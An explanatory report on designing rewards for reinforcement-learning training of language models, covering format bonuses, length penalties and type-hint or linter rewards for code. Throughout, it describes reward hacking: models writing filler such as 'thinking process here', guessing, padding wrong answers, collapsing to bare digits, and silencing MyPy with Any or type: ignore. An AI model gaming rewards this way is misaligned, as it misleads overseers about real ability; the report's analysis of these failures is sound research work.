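Partial credit can reward a near miss too much. *TwiSTAR* (2026), which trains a model to recommend products, gives a reward of 1 for an item code in exactly the right format, 0.2 for something that resembles one and −1 for anything else. An output that only resembles an item code therefore gets 60% of the difference between the lowest reward and the highest.

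In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and revised the reward as they saw the model exploit gaps in it. Under their early rules, the model skipped the reasoning block, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or went back to reasoning after answering. It also filled the reasoning block by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here". The paper doesn't report how often each behaviour occurred.

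A format reward can encourage guessing because a guess is less likely to break the format. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trains a model to examine long videos in several steps, tried a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward. The model soon skipped the steps and answered immediately, even at random, because each step risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. A long maths solution carries a similar risk, since it is more likely than a short guess to lose a tag or hit the token limit.

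### Training on format alone

In 2026 an experimenter built a small open testbed that separates the format reward from the accuracy reward. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, with eight completions per problem. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer in tags. Each of three runs used a different reward, and the experimenter measured format compliance and accuracy every 20 steps. An answer counted as correct if the last number in the completion was right.

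| Reward | Format compliance, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

Training on format alone gave a perfect reward curve and a model that could hardly do arithmetic. Most of the damage came by step 20, when compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The experimenter argues that the format term saturated, which left every advantage close to zero and nothing in the training to protect accuracy. That may explain why the model never recovered, but accuracy fell while compliance was still climbing, so the updates that taught the tags probably caused the drop.

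With the combined reward, accuracy rose almost as much as it did without the format term. The experimenter had predicted that format, being easier to learn, would crowd out accuracy. These weights satisfy the dominance condition, since a correct answer without tags earns 0.7 and a wrong answer with tags earns 0.3. With one run per reward and 50 evaluation problems, the difference between 0.325 and 0.335 is not meaningful, but the collapse to 0.025 is too large to attribute to the small sample.

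### How a format bonus raises measured accuracy

The testbed also compares three answer extractors, the pieces of code that find the answer in a completion. The experimenter sampled 500 completions and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the final answer in each. The experimenter also labelled 50 completions by hand. Haiku agreed with 48 of these labels, and the other two were labelling mistakes by the experimenter. Judged by the answers Haiku identified, 140 of the 500 completions (28%) were correct.

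| Extractor | What it counts as correct | Correct completions found, of 140 | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The right number anywhere in the text | 135 | 38% |
| Last number | The right number at the end | 128 | 27% |
| Strict tag | The right number inside the answer tags | 44 | 9% |

The lenient extractor's score is too high because it also credited 57 wrong completions in which the right number appeared somewhere in the working. The strict extractor almost never credits a wrong completion, but it misses more than two-thirds of the correct answers because they lack tags. Any training that teaches the model to use the tags will therefore raise the strict score, even if the model gets no better at maths.

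This happened in a run that used the strict extractor as the accuracy reward. The strict extractor's score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890. At the start, about 24% of the completions in the right format were correct. If that share had stayed the same, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 0.213, which is two-thirds of the gain. Under the last-number extractor, the model scored 0.265 before training and 0.282 after.

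The testbed doesn't show that the most faithful extractor also makes the best reward. When the model always chose its most probable token, training on the last-number reward cut its judged accuracy from 0.460 to 0.320. When the model sampled its tokens, as it does in training, the last-number score rose from 0.265 to 0.325. Since this was one run and 50 test problems, the contradiction is mainly a warning that the decoding method can also change the conclusion.

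The same effect inflates results for larger, released models. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning on maths with the three models they started from. Lyu scored the same outputs twice on multiple-choice tests outside maths, first with extractors from public code and then with an extractor that reads a stated answer either in a box or in plain text. In the comparisons where the public extractors reported a clear gain and Lyu's extractor could read enough of both models' answers, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. The share falls to 75% when Lyu includes every comparison with a nonzero reported gain. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, for example, an extractor that reads only boxes measured a gain of 30.6 points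 for Qwen2.5-7B. Lyu's extractor measured 9.8, because the original model had often written the right letter in a sentence. When language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, they put the format share at 77%.

Three of the four trained models come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for format. So a model can learn to use the box, and inflate its score by doing so, without any explicit bonus. The inflation depends on the model not already boxing its answers. On free-form maths, where both versions boxed nearly every answer, the extractors that read only the last box produced almost no false gain. Lyu also found almost none in a 32-billion-parameter pair that used a different training recipe.

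This helps reconcile two results. Format-only training ruined the half-billion-parameter model in the testbed, yet Lyu cites earlier work in which a reward for merely producing a box recovered about half the gain from a true correctness reward on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The testbed measured accuracy by the last number, which it could usually read without tags, so it missed few answers when tags were absent. An evaluation that reads a maths model's answers only from boxes can miss many when the boxes are absent. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B closely followed the number of boxes it wrote. On several benchmarks, though, accuracy kept rising after boxes had become common, so better formatting may not account for all of the gain.

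The Qwen maths models are also unusual. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. A designer who sees accuracy rise under a format reward on a Qwen maths model should repeat the run on another model family before attributing the gain to the bonus.

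### Collapse in models of a billion parameters or fewer

Small models seem especially prone to learning the bonus instead of the task. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models of at most a billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model in the testbed. They used the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, sampled 16 completions of at most 200 tokens for each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The baseline reward, modelled on DeepSeek-R1's, added an integer reward and an XML reward (for the required tags) to the correctness reward.

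In a Qwen2.5-0.5B run plotted in the paper, the completions shrank drastically. Le and colleagues report that answers in such collapses could be as short as 10 tokens. As the length dropped, the integer reward spiked, the correctness reward stayed low and the XML reward did not change. They conclude that training was pushing the model towards a minimal output made only of digits. The flat XML reward suggests that the model earned the integer reward without using the tags, which is possible if the extractor falls back on the whole completion. A 10-token answer is too short to work through a school word problem but can easily contain a whole number.

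Le and colleagues use the name *reward mode collapse* for two related failures. In one, the model mainly optimises a simpler reward, usually one for format, at the expense of correctness. In the other, having several rewards keeps the model from learning any of them well. Falcon3-1B-Instruct is their example of the first. Under the baseline, it quickly learned the integer and XML rewards, but its correctness reward did not improve. The table gives average GSM8K test scores before training and at the last checkpoint.

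| Model | Before training | After the baseline reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Falcon3-1B | 32.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.3% | 36.2% |

Collapse is therefore possible but not certain at this size, since the Llama model gained 10 points from the same three kinds of reward. The Qwen scores also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Le and colleagues scored the models with an extractor that counts a badly formatted answer as wrong, so part of any change in score may come from a change in format. They also used the baseline to show the advantages of their own method, which rewards resemblance to past successes.

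The integer reward seems to be the main cause of the Qwen collapse. When Le and colleagues trained the same model without it, on harder problems whose answers were not always whole numbers, the baseline did not collapse. However, they also changed the data, the token cap and the number of passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### The case for having no format bonus

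*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no format bonus. Its reward is 1 if the text inside the answer tags matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt describes the layout and ends with the opening reasoning tag, so the model's completion starts inside the reasoning block. With this prompt, even base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often produced the right layout, and they quickly adopted it during training. Hu and colleagues add that complicated reward functions were unnecessary in preliminary experiments and could leave room for reward hacking.

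The model still learns the format under this reward. A correct answer outside the tags earns nothing, so whenever the model succeeds, the update reinforces the tags along with the solution. Unlike a separate format bonus, this reward gives a wrong answer nothing for its tags, so the model doesn't learn to produce well-formatted wrong answers from groups with no correct answer.

The team got good results at every size it tried, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME competition, against 47.0% for a model DeepSeek trained from the same base. The scores show that a strong model can be trained without a format reward, but they don't isolate the effect of removing it, because the two teams used different data and algorithms.

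### When a model's answers cannot be parsed

A format bonus is most justified when the model rarely uses the required format. Suppose a model writes the tags in 5% of its completions and solves the problem in 20%, independently of whether it writes the tags. Only 1% of completions then earn a reward for correct answers inside the tags, so about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. If the model always wrote the tags, 83% of groups would. A format bonus could quickly teach the model to write the tags, because most groups of sixteen already contain a completion that has them.

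Some experiments support this. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems in ten languages. Without the format reward, the models often skipped steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially in languages such as Thai and Swahili and at the smallest size. In the testbed, the accuracy-only run ended with 6% of completions in the required format, so a program that needed the tags could not use most of its output.

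But a designer can often solve the parsing problem without adding a reward. Le and colleagues found that Llama3.2-1B earned no correctness reward until they put a worked example in the prompt. Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, which made the layout much easier for a base model to follow. A more tolerant extractor also helps. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths under various sets of rewards. With one set of three rewards, accepting answers outside the prescribed tag raised measured accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, because the model had often put correct answers in the wrong tag. Changing the prompt or the extractor adds no reward for the model to game, so it is worth trying before a bonus.

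### Patches and the shortcuts they open

Xie and colleagues responded to their model's shortcuts by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. This stops a model from answering twice or returning to its reasoning after it answers. They also required the reasoning to be genuine, but a text pattern can't check that, and a model can satisfy any rule about tag order by writing "thinking process here" between the tags. A stricter pattern also rejects more responses with genuine reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python that broke the required format, even after Xie and colleagues penalised certain styles of markup, and they chose a different starting model.

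Wu and colleagues give the format reward only if the reasoning block has at least 100 characters, a rule they added to stop the model from writing a few words and then answering. *TwiSTAR* sets the minimum at 20 characters and gives −1 to anything shorter. An empty block fails under either rule, but a model can pass with padding. Many school word problems are longer than 100 characters, so copying out the question is often enough. Padding also works when the reward counts lines of reasoning. If the reward also contains a length penalty, a model can minimise the penalty and still meet the minimum by writing just enough filler and then guessing.

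**Penalties in place of bonuses.** Replacing a bonus of 1 for good format with a penalty of 1 for bad format has no effect in GRPO, because it lowers every reward by 1 and GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward. A penalty makes a difference only if it is larger than the bonus it replaces, or if it overrides the reward for a correct answer.

Zeng and colleagues tested a format penalty that overrides correctness. They gave −1 to any completion without a boxed answer, even a correct one, so a model could score higher by boxing a wrong guess than by leaving a correct answer unboxed. In a group with three correct unboxed answers and five wrong boxed ones, the correct answers have an advantage of −1.29 and the wrong ones +0.77. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer completions without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow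 the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the correctness reward alone, the Llama model's average score across the maths benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

The final reward in *Logic-RL* also penalises bad formatting heavily, giving 1 for a correct layout and −1 for a faulty one. The answer then earns 2 if it is right, −1.5 if it is wrong and −2 if the program can't parse it. A correctly formatted wrong answer therefore totals −0.5, while an answer with a faulty layout that can't be parsed totals −3, even if the solution is right. This reward worked for a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well. For a weaker model, the difference of 2.5 would strongly encourage correctly formatted guesses.

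Even when nearly every completion has the tags, the format bonus may not be safe to delete. It seldom affects an update at that point, but it still strongly discourages lapses. In a group of sixteen wrong answers, a single completion without tags has an advantage of about −3.87.

The effect of removing the format bonus depends on the correctness reward. If that reward checks only the text inside the answer tags, it still encourages the model to use them but doesn't directly encourage it to keep the reasoning block, which the model may drop on problems where a guess is often right. If the reward accepts the right number anywhere in the output, the answer tags may disappear as well, and a model can improve its chances by listing several candidate answers.

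A designer can also remove the format bonus too late. In the testbed's format-only run, the bonus was almost saturated by step 20, when accuracy had already fallen to 0.060. A correctness reward introduced at that point would have had few correct completions to reinforce. If every problem were equally hard, about 61% of groups of eight completions would have contained no correct ones.

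## Rewarding short answers in maths

One argument for rewarding short maths answers is that long ones are usually worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong across six benchmarks, even when they ended well before the token limit. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On MATH-500, its correct answers averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong ones averaged 10,436.

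But both comparisons mix easy problems with hard ones. A model writes more on a hard problem and is also more likely to get it wrong, so the gap doesn't show that a shorter answer to the same problem would be better. A length reward changes how long the model works on each problem. Some length rewards lead the model to stop before it has found the answer, and others lead it to pad its failed attempts with useless text.

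### Six forms of length reward

A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token. A hard cut-off gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a limit, such as the 4,000 tokens used in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A group-relative penalty depends on how an answer's length compares with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt. The cosine reward, from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025), moves smoothly from one value for an empty answer to another at the token limit, with separate values for correct and wrong answers. The powered penalty, from *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks as they get longer. Discounting multiplies the reward by a number just below 1, once for each token.

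In the table, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. For the group-relative penalty, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the group's average, and $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. The worked values assume $z = 1$. The cosine reward uses Yeo and colleagues' settings. As length increases to the limit of 14,336 tokens, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones.

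| Form | Reward | Correct answer of 2,500 tokens | Wrong answer of 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $c - 0.0001L$ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Hard cut-off | $c$ if $L \le 4{,}000$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group-relative | $c\,(1 - 0.4\,s(z))$ | 0.71 | 0 |
| Cosine | $r_{\max} + \frac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_{\max})(1 + \cos(\pi L / L_{\max}))$ | 1.93 | −9.27 |
| Powered | $c\,(1 + 4/\sqrt{L})$ | 1.08 | 0 |
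| Discounted | $c \times 0.9999^L$ | 0.78 | 0 |

(The formula printed in Yeo and colleagues' appendix swaps the two end values, so anyone copying it should check which way the reward runs.)

Among wrong answers, the linear penalty gives more reward to shorter ones and the cosine reward gives more to longer ones. The other four forms give every wrong answer zero, so a model can't increase its reward by changing a wrong answer's length.

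Even a run with no length reward caps the length of answers. A generous limit is the simplest safeguard against penalising useful reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that Light-R1 was trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens and that its answers settled at about 9,000. *Light-R1* (2025) describes the growth in length as stable. Another project, DeepScaleR, started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved each time.

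### Stopping too early

Suppose a model can guess at once, using $\ell$ tokens and succeeding with probability $q$, or reason for $L$ tokens and succeed with probability $p$. Under a linear penalty of $\alpha$ per token, reasoning earns more on average only if

$$p - q > \alpha (L - \ell)$$

At the table's rate of 0.0001 per token, an extra 500 tokens must raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points to offset the penalty, and an extra 5,000 must raise it by 50. With a rate that suits school word problems, reasoning through many competition problems therefore lowers the expected reward.

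Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on each step creates strong local optima, because a model may end its answer to avoid further penalties instead of solving the problem. They add that the penalty has to be large enough to affect the model's choices without outweighing the reward for a correct answer, and that the right size differs between problems. They did not test this reasoning by training a model with such a penalty.

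GRPO makes the problem worse when every answer in a group is wrong, because it gives the shortest ones positive advantages however small $\alpha$ is.

One remedy is to penalise distance from a target length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes LCPO, a method that puts a target of $n$ tokens in the prompt. In its exact-length version, the reward is $c - \alpha|n - L|$, where $c$ is the reward for correctness and $L$ is the output length, so a 50-token guess loses reward when the target is 2,000. However, a model that solves the problem in 1,500 tokens gains reward by adding 500 more, even if they are filler. *L1* (2025), which introduced the method, reports accuracy on maths 20 percentage points higher than with earlier ways to control length. It also reports that the trained model reasoned unexpectedly well in short answers and outperformed the much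 larger GPT-4o at the same length.

If wrong answers score zero, short failures earn nothing, but short guesses still earn a reward when they happen to be right. Under the powered penalty in the table, a correct 25-token answer earns 1.8 and a correct 10,000-token answer earns 1.04. A random 25-token guess at a question with four options earns 0.45 on average, so a 10,000-token answer earns more on average only if it is right over 43% of the time. A hard cut-off has a similar effect on problems that need more tokens than the limit allows, because full reasoning earns nothing and a lucky guess earns 1.

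Discounting can also make a model give up on an approach too soon. Yeo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, which can assign credit to each token separately. At a discount of 0.99, a token 500 tokens before the end receives less than 1% of the final reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.4% before reinforcement learning. After it, accuracy was 57.8% with no discount on the correctness reward, 55.2% at 0.999 and 47.9% at 0.99. The discounted models wrote "alternatively" more often as they dropped one approach after another. Fatemi and colleagues later explained that, in general, a model may not learn the value of reaching the answer if the solution needs more steps than the discount lets it look ahead.

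### How far a powered penalty can go

Ling and colleagues trained two smaller models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had learned to imitate its reasoning. They used 3,200 problems from GSM8K, with eight answers to each and a limit of 2,000 tokens, and averaged three runs per setting. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at several values of the coefficient (the 4 in the formula above), with the average number of tokens in brackets.

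| Coefficient | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

At a coefficient of 8, the model scored almost as well as before on GSM8K while using less than a tenth of the tokens, but it lost about 4 percentage points on each of the harder tests. At 10, it lost 13.5 points on MATH-500 but only 5 on GSM8K. Testing the model only on the kind of problem used in training would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

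This happened even though every correct answer earned more than every wrong one, as the dominance condition requires. At a coefficient of 10, 133-token answers that are right 71% of the time earn slightly more on average than 1,000-token answers that are always right.

A moderate penalty did better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At a coefficient of 2, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K, from 82.9% to 85.1% on MATH-500 and from 27.7% to 33.3% on AIME, and answers were shorter on all three. But Ling and colleagues report no run with a coefficient of 0, so some of the gain may come from the correctness reward and the 2,000-token limit.

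They also report a sharper collapse under the group-relative penalty. At a coefficient of 0.4, both models' answers suddenly became much shorter on the harder tests and accuracy fell significantly. Ling and colleagues explain that a penalty subtracted from 1 can bring the reward for a long correct answer close to zero, as if the answer were wrong. At 0.4 the reward for a correct answer can't fall below 0.6, so this effect explains only part of the collapse. The penalty may also be too strong on hard problems, because it depends on an answer's rank within its group and stays just as large when every answer is long.

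Ling and colleagues designed the powered penalty to avoid this. With a coefficient of 4, correct answers of 300 and 600 tokens differ in reward by 0.068, while answers of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens differ by only 0.008. The penalty therefore matters much less on problems that need long reasoning. GRPO undoes this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which in an all-correct group scales either difference up to advantages of ordinary size. When Ling and colleagues tried GRPO, answers shortened very rapidly and training prioritised brevity over accuracy, though they report no figures for those runs. They switched to RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

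All-correct groups therefore need care too, although they are the natural place to reward brevity. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes one safeguard, GRPO-λ, which applies a length penalty only to the prompts with the highest share of correct answers. Otherwise, according to the survey, length penalties tend to cause an abrupt loss of accuracy, often early in training. GRPO-λ spares problems the model is still learning to solve, but it applies the penalty where dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies it most.

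A KL penalty can shorten answers even without a length reward. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems. The model never solved any of them, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Its answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter answers incur a smaller penalty. This can't happen under TRL's default settings, which have no KL penalty.

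### Padding wrong answers

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on long solutions, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models wrote longer and longer answers until many reached the token limit, and accuracy fell. The researchers designed the cosine reward to fix this, and it kept length and accuracy much steadier in the Llama model. It favours short correct answers, but it penalises short wrong answers more than long wrong ones to encourage the model to keep working on problems it hasn't solved.

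A model can also reduce that penalty by padding its wrong answers. With Yeo and colleagues' settings, a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens receives a reward of −8.54 and one of 10,752 tokens receives −1.46. Tripling the length of a wrong answer therefore raises its reward by about 7, while rewards for correct answers span a range of only 1. After enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches.

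The cosine reward encouraged length more when the model's accuracy in training was lower, and the model then repeated itself more. To counter this, Yeo and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.05 to each token in any run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the answer. This shortened answers and improved benchmark results. Penalising the repeated tokens worked better than subtracting the penalty from the whole answer's reward. The check only detects exact repetition, so a model could still pad its answer by rewording earlier text.

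Even without a length reward, models can fill the available space with repeated text, as Zeng and colleagues saw in unstable training runs that rewarded correctness. Researchers therefore need to read the answers before treating a rise in length as better reasoning or as gaming.

### How GRPO's loss favours long failures

A second cause of padding is that the original GRPO loss adds up a term for each token in a completion and divides the sum by the completion's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this reduces the penalty on each token when a wrong answer is longer. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.005 in a 200-token answer and −0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer. Among correct answers, shorter ones get a stronger positive push on each token.

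Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the token limit and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. Some of the growth that researchers had taken for deeper reasoning may therefore come from the loss. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't measure their separate effects.

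Other results are consistent with this. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a supervised fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and wrong answers than when it trained only on correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers under GRPO grew from an average of 281 tokens early in training to 295 later, while correct answers stayed at 212. The increase is small and was measured on only 100 school problems.

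The division by length may not be the only cause. Fatemi and colleagues show that a negative advantage also lowers the probability of the token that ends a wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to continue. This would still happen if the loss were divided by a constant instead of by length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL, even though the PPO formula doesn't contain it. A designer who sees wrong answers getting longer should therefore check how the trainer averages the loss before adding a brevity bonus. Correcting the average removes one cause of the extra length without adding a reward that the model could game.

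The choice of problems can also shorten answers without a length reward. Fatemi and colleagues trained the two small R1 models with PPO on eight competition problems that the models could sometimes solve. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 fell from 3,718 to 2,041 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.3%. Both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points on each of three maths tests. Their average accuracy still rose slightly because both improved on multiple-choice science questions, the smaller model by 12.5 points. The reward gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer, so some of that gain may come from better formatting, as Lyu found in similar comparisons.

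### The case that optimisation is to blame

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that shorter reasoning need not reduce accuracy. Their penalty is a plain cut-off at 4,000 tokens, and they blame the accuracy lost in earlier work on how the trainers optimised the reward. They trained the small R1 models on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers to each prompt, and identified three faults.

A low length limit makes advantages noisy because many sound answers get a reward of zero for running too long. If only one of 16 answers finishes in time and is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. The DLER training recipe still subtracts the group's average reward, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. Accuracy on AIME kept falling with GRPO's usual division, but with DLER's it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar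 length.

During training the model settled on a narrow set of responses, a problem known as entropy collapse. GRPO's clipping rule blocked updates to rare tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. The recipe raises the upper clipping limit to allow these updates.

Too few prompts were useful for training. At first, all 16 answers earned zero on about half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of prompts. The recipe discards both kinds of prompt and samples more until the batch is full. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000.

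The table compares the models before and after training. The last column averages five maths benchmarks.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion | 84.3% to 87.0% | 29.8% to 34.4% | 10,499 to 2,466 |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | 93.6% to 94.2% | 55.4% to 55.6% | 7,747 to 2,405 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 8 billion | 95.4% to 95.0% | 66.4% to 63.5% | 5,996 to 2,735 |

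Answers became 77% shorter in the smallest model and 69% shorter in the 7-billion-parameter one, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks in both. Liu, Dong and colleagues used the same recipe with more elaborate penalties, including a cosine one, but these only traded accuracy against length and did no better overall than the cut-off.

The 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, lost almost 3 points on AIME. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to public training problems that were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model. Answers were still 46% shorter.

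Accuracy on a single attempt also misses a loss that appears over several attempts. When the original 7-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 83.3% of them at least once, while the model trained to give shorter answers solved 75.2%. The shorter-answer model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. It still reached that score faster, in 85 seconds rather than 221, so it may be the better choice in practice. But the gap at 16 attempts suggests that training made the model less likely to solve some hard problems on any given try.

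On balance, the findings support the concern about small bonuses. Dividing by each group's standard deviation and training on unanimous groups are two of the ways a minor term can dominate GRPO. Ling and colleagues separately dropped that division because it made answers shrink too fast.

A cut-off is also hard to game, because a wrong answer earns zero at any length. DLER's success with a cut-off doesn't show that good optimisation would make a linear penalty safe. DLER discards a group of answers if their total rewards are identical, so with a cut-off it drops any group in which every answer is wrong. With a linear penalty, wrong answers of different lengths earn different rewards, so the same filter would keep the group and training would reinforce the shortest ones. Filtering on correctness alone would avoid this problem.

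Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried setting the limit by difficulty, at 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solved and 4,000 for the rest. This cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average response length by another 10%, but its AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Zhu and Li (2025) found in their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, that the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 models were among the most common starting points in research on shorter reasoning. In Ling and colleagues' results, the larger model could shorten its GSM8K answers much further before losing accuracy, probably because the problems were easy for it. A coefficient that works on one model may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

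### What shorter solutions leave out

A student or a reviewer may need steps that the model can do without. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the original model used 265 tokens to solve a problem about a car wash, working through it in its reasoning and again in its answer. The trained model used 54 tokens, removing only the repetition and keeping both of the problem's calculations. After training, 26 of 1,319 answers to GSM8K problems contained a separate reasoning block, while all 30 answers to the AIME problems did.

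The effect on harder problems is less clear. Liu, Dong and colleagues counted each paragraph of an AIME solution as a step. Training cut the average number of steps from 245 to 108 in correct solutions and from 736 to 131 in wrong ones. Words that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "However", also became much rarer. Zhu and Li cite earlier work in which a model's first attempt at a solution usually contained the right answer and later checks added little. Much of what disappeared may therefore be rechecking, but counting paragraphs doesn't show whether a lost paragraph was a redundant check or a necessary step in the argument.

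A designer could tell them apart using Think-Bench, a test that Zhu and Li describe. Its creators had Claude 3.7 write reasoning for 1,375 problems in maths, physics and chemistry, then identified the steps that a solution must include. The designer could count how many of those steps a model includes before and after training. A reward that checks only the final answer and the length would favour omitting any step that the model doesn't need, even if a reader needs it.

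## Rewarding type hints, linter scores and short code

Programmers keep reading and changing code long after it passes its tests, so a reward designer may want to reward more than a correct result. Static analysers can quickly score some of what helps those programmers, such as type hints and the absence of simple faults. But an analyser scores code by the faults it finds, so a nearly empty file also gets the best score.

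### Three type-hint rewards and one broken function

Suppose a task asks for a function that turns a number of minutes into text, such as "30 minutes", and a model writes this:

```python
def label(minutes):
    return minutes + " minutes"
```

Python can't add a number to text, so the function fails on every valid input. MyPy, a static analyser that checks Python code against its type hints, would find the mistake if a hint declared `minutes` to be a whole number.

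A designer could reward the share of parameters and return values that have type hints, the absence of MyPy errors, or the absence of errors under MyPy's strict settings. The table shows how five versions of the function score on each measure, though all five fail when run.

| Version | Hints | Default MyPy | Strict MyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate hints: `minutes: int`, returning `str` | All | 1 error | 1 error |
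| No hints | None | No errors | 1 error |
| `Any` for the parameter and the return value | All | No errors | No errors |
| Accurate hints, and `# type: ignore` on the second line | All | No errors | No errors |
| Accurate hints, and `cast(str, minutes)` in place of `minutes` | All | No errors | No errors |

The first version is the most useful to a programmer because its hints expose the bug. Under the default settings, it is also the only version that would not earn a no-errors reward.

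`Any` is a type that fits every value. MyPy's *Dynamically typed code* describes it as a way to disable type checking locally. The type checker reports no error whatever a program does with an `Any` value, and most values computed from it become `Any` too. A bonus that only counts hints rewards `minutes: Any` as much as `minutes: int`, so a model can earn the whole bonus by using `Any` for every hint.

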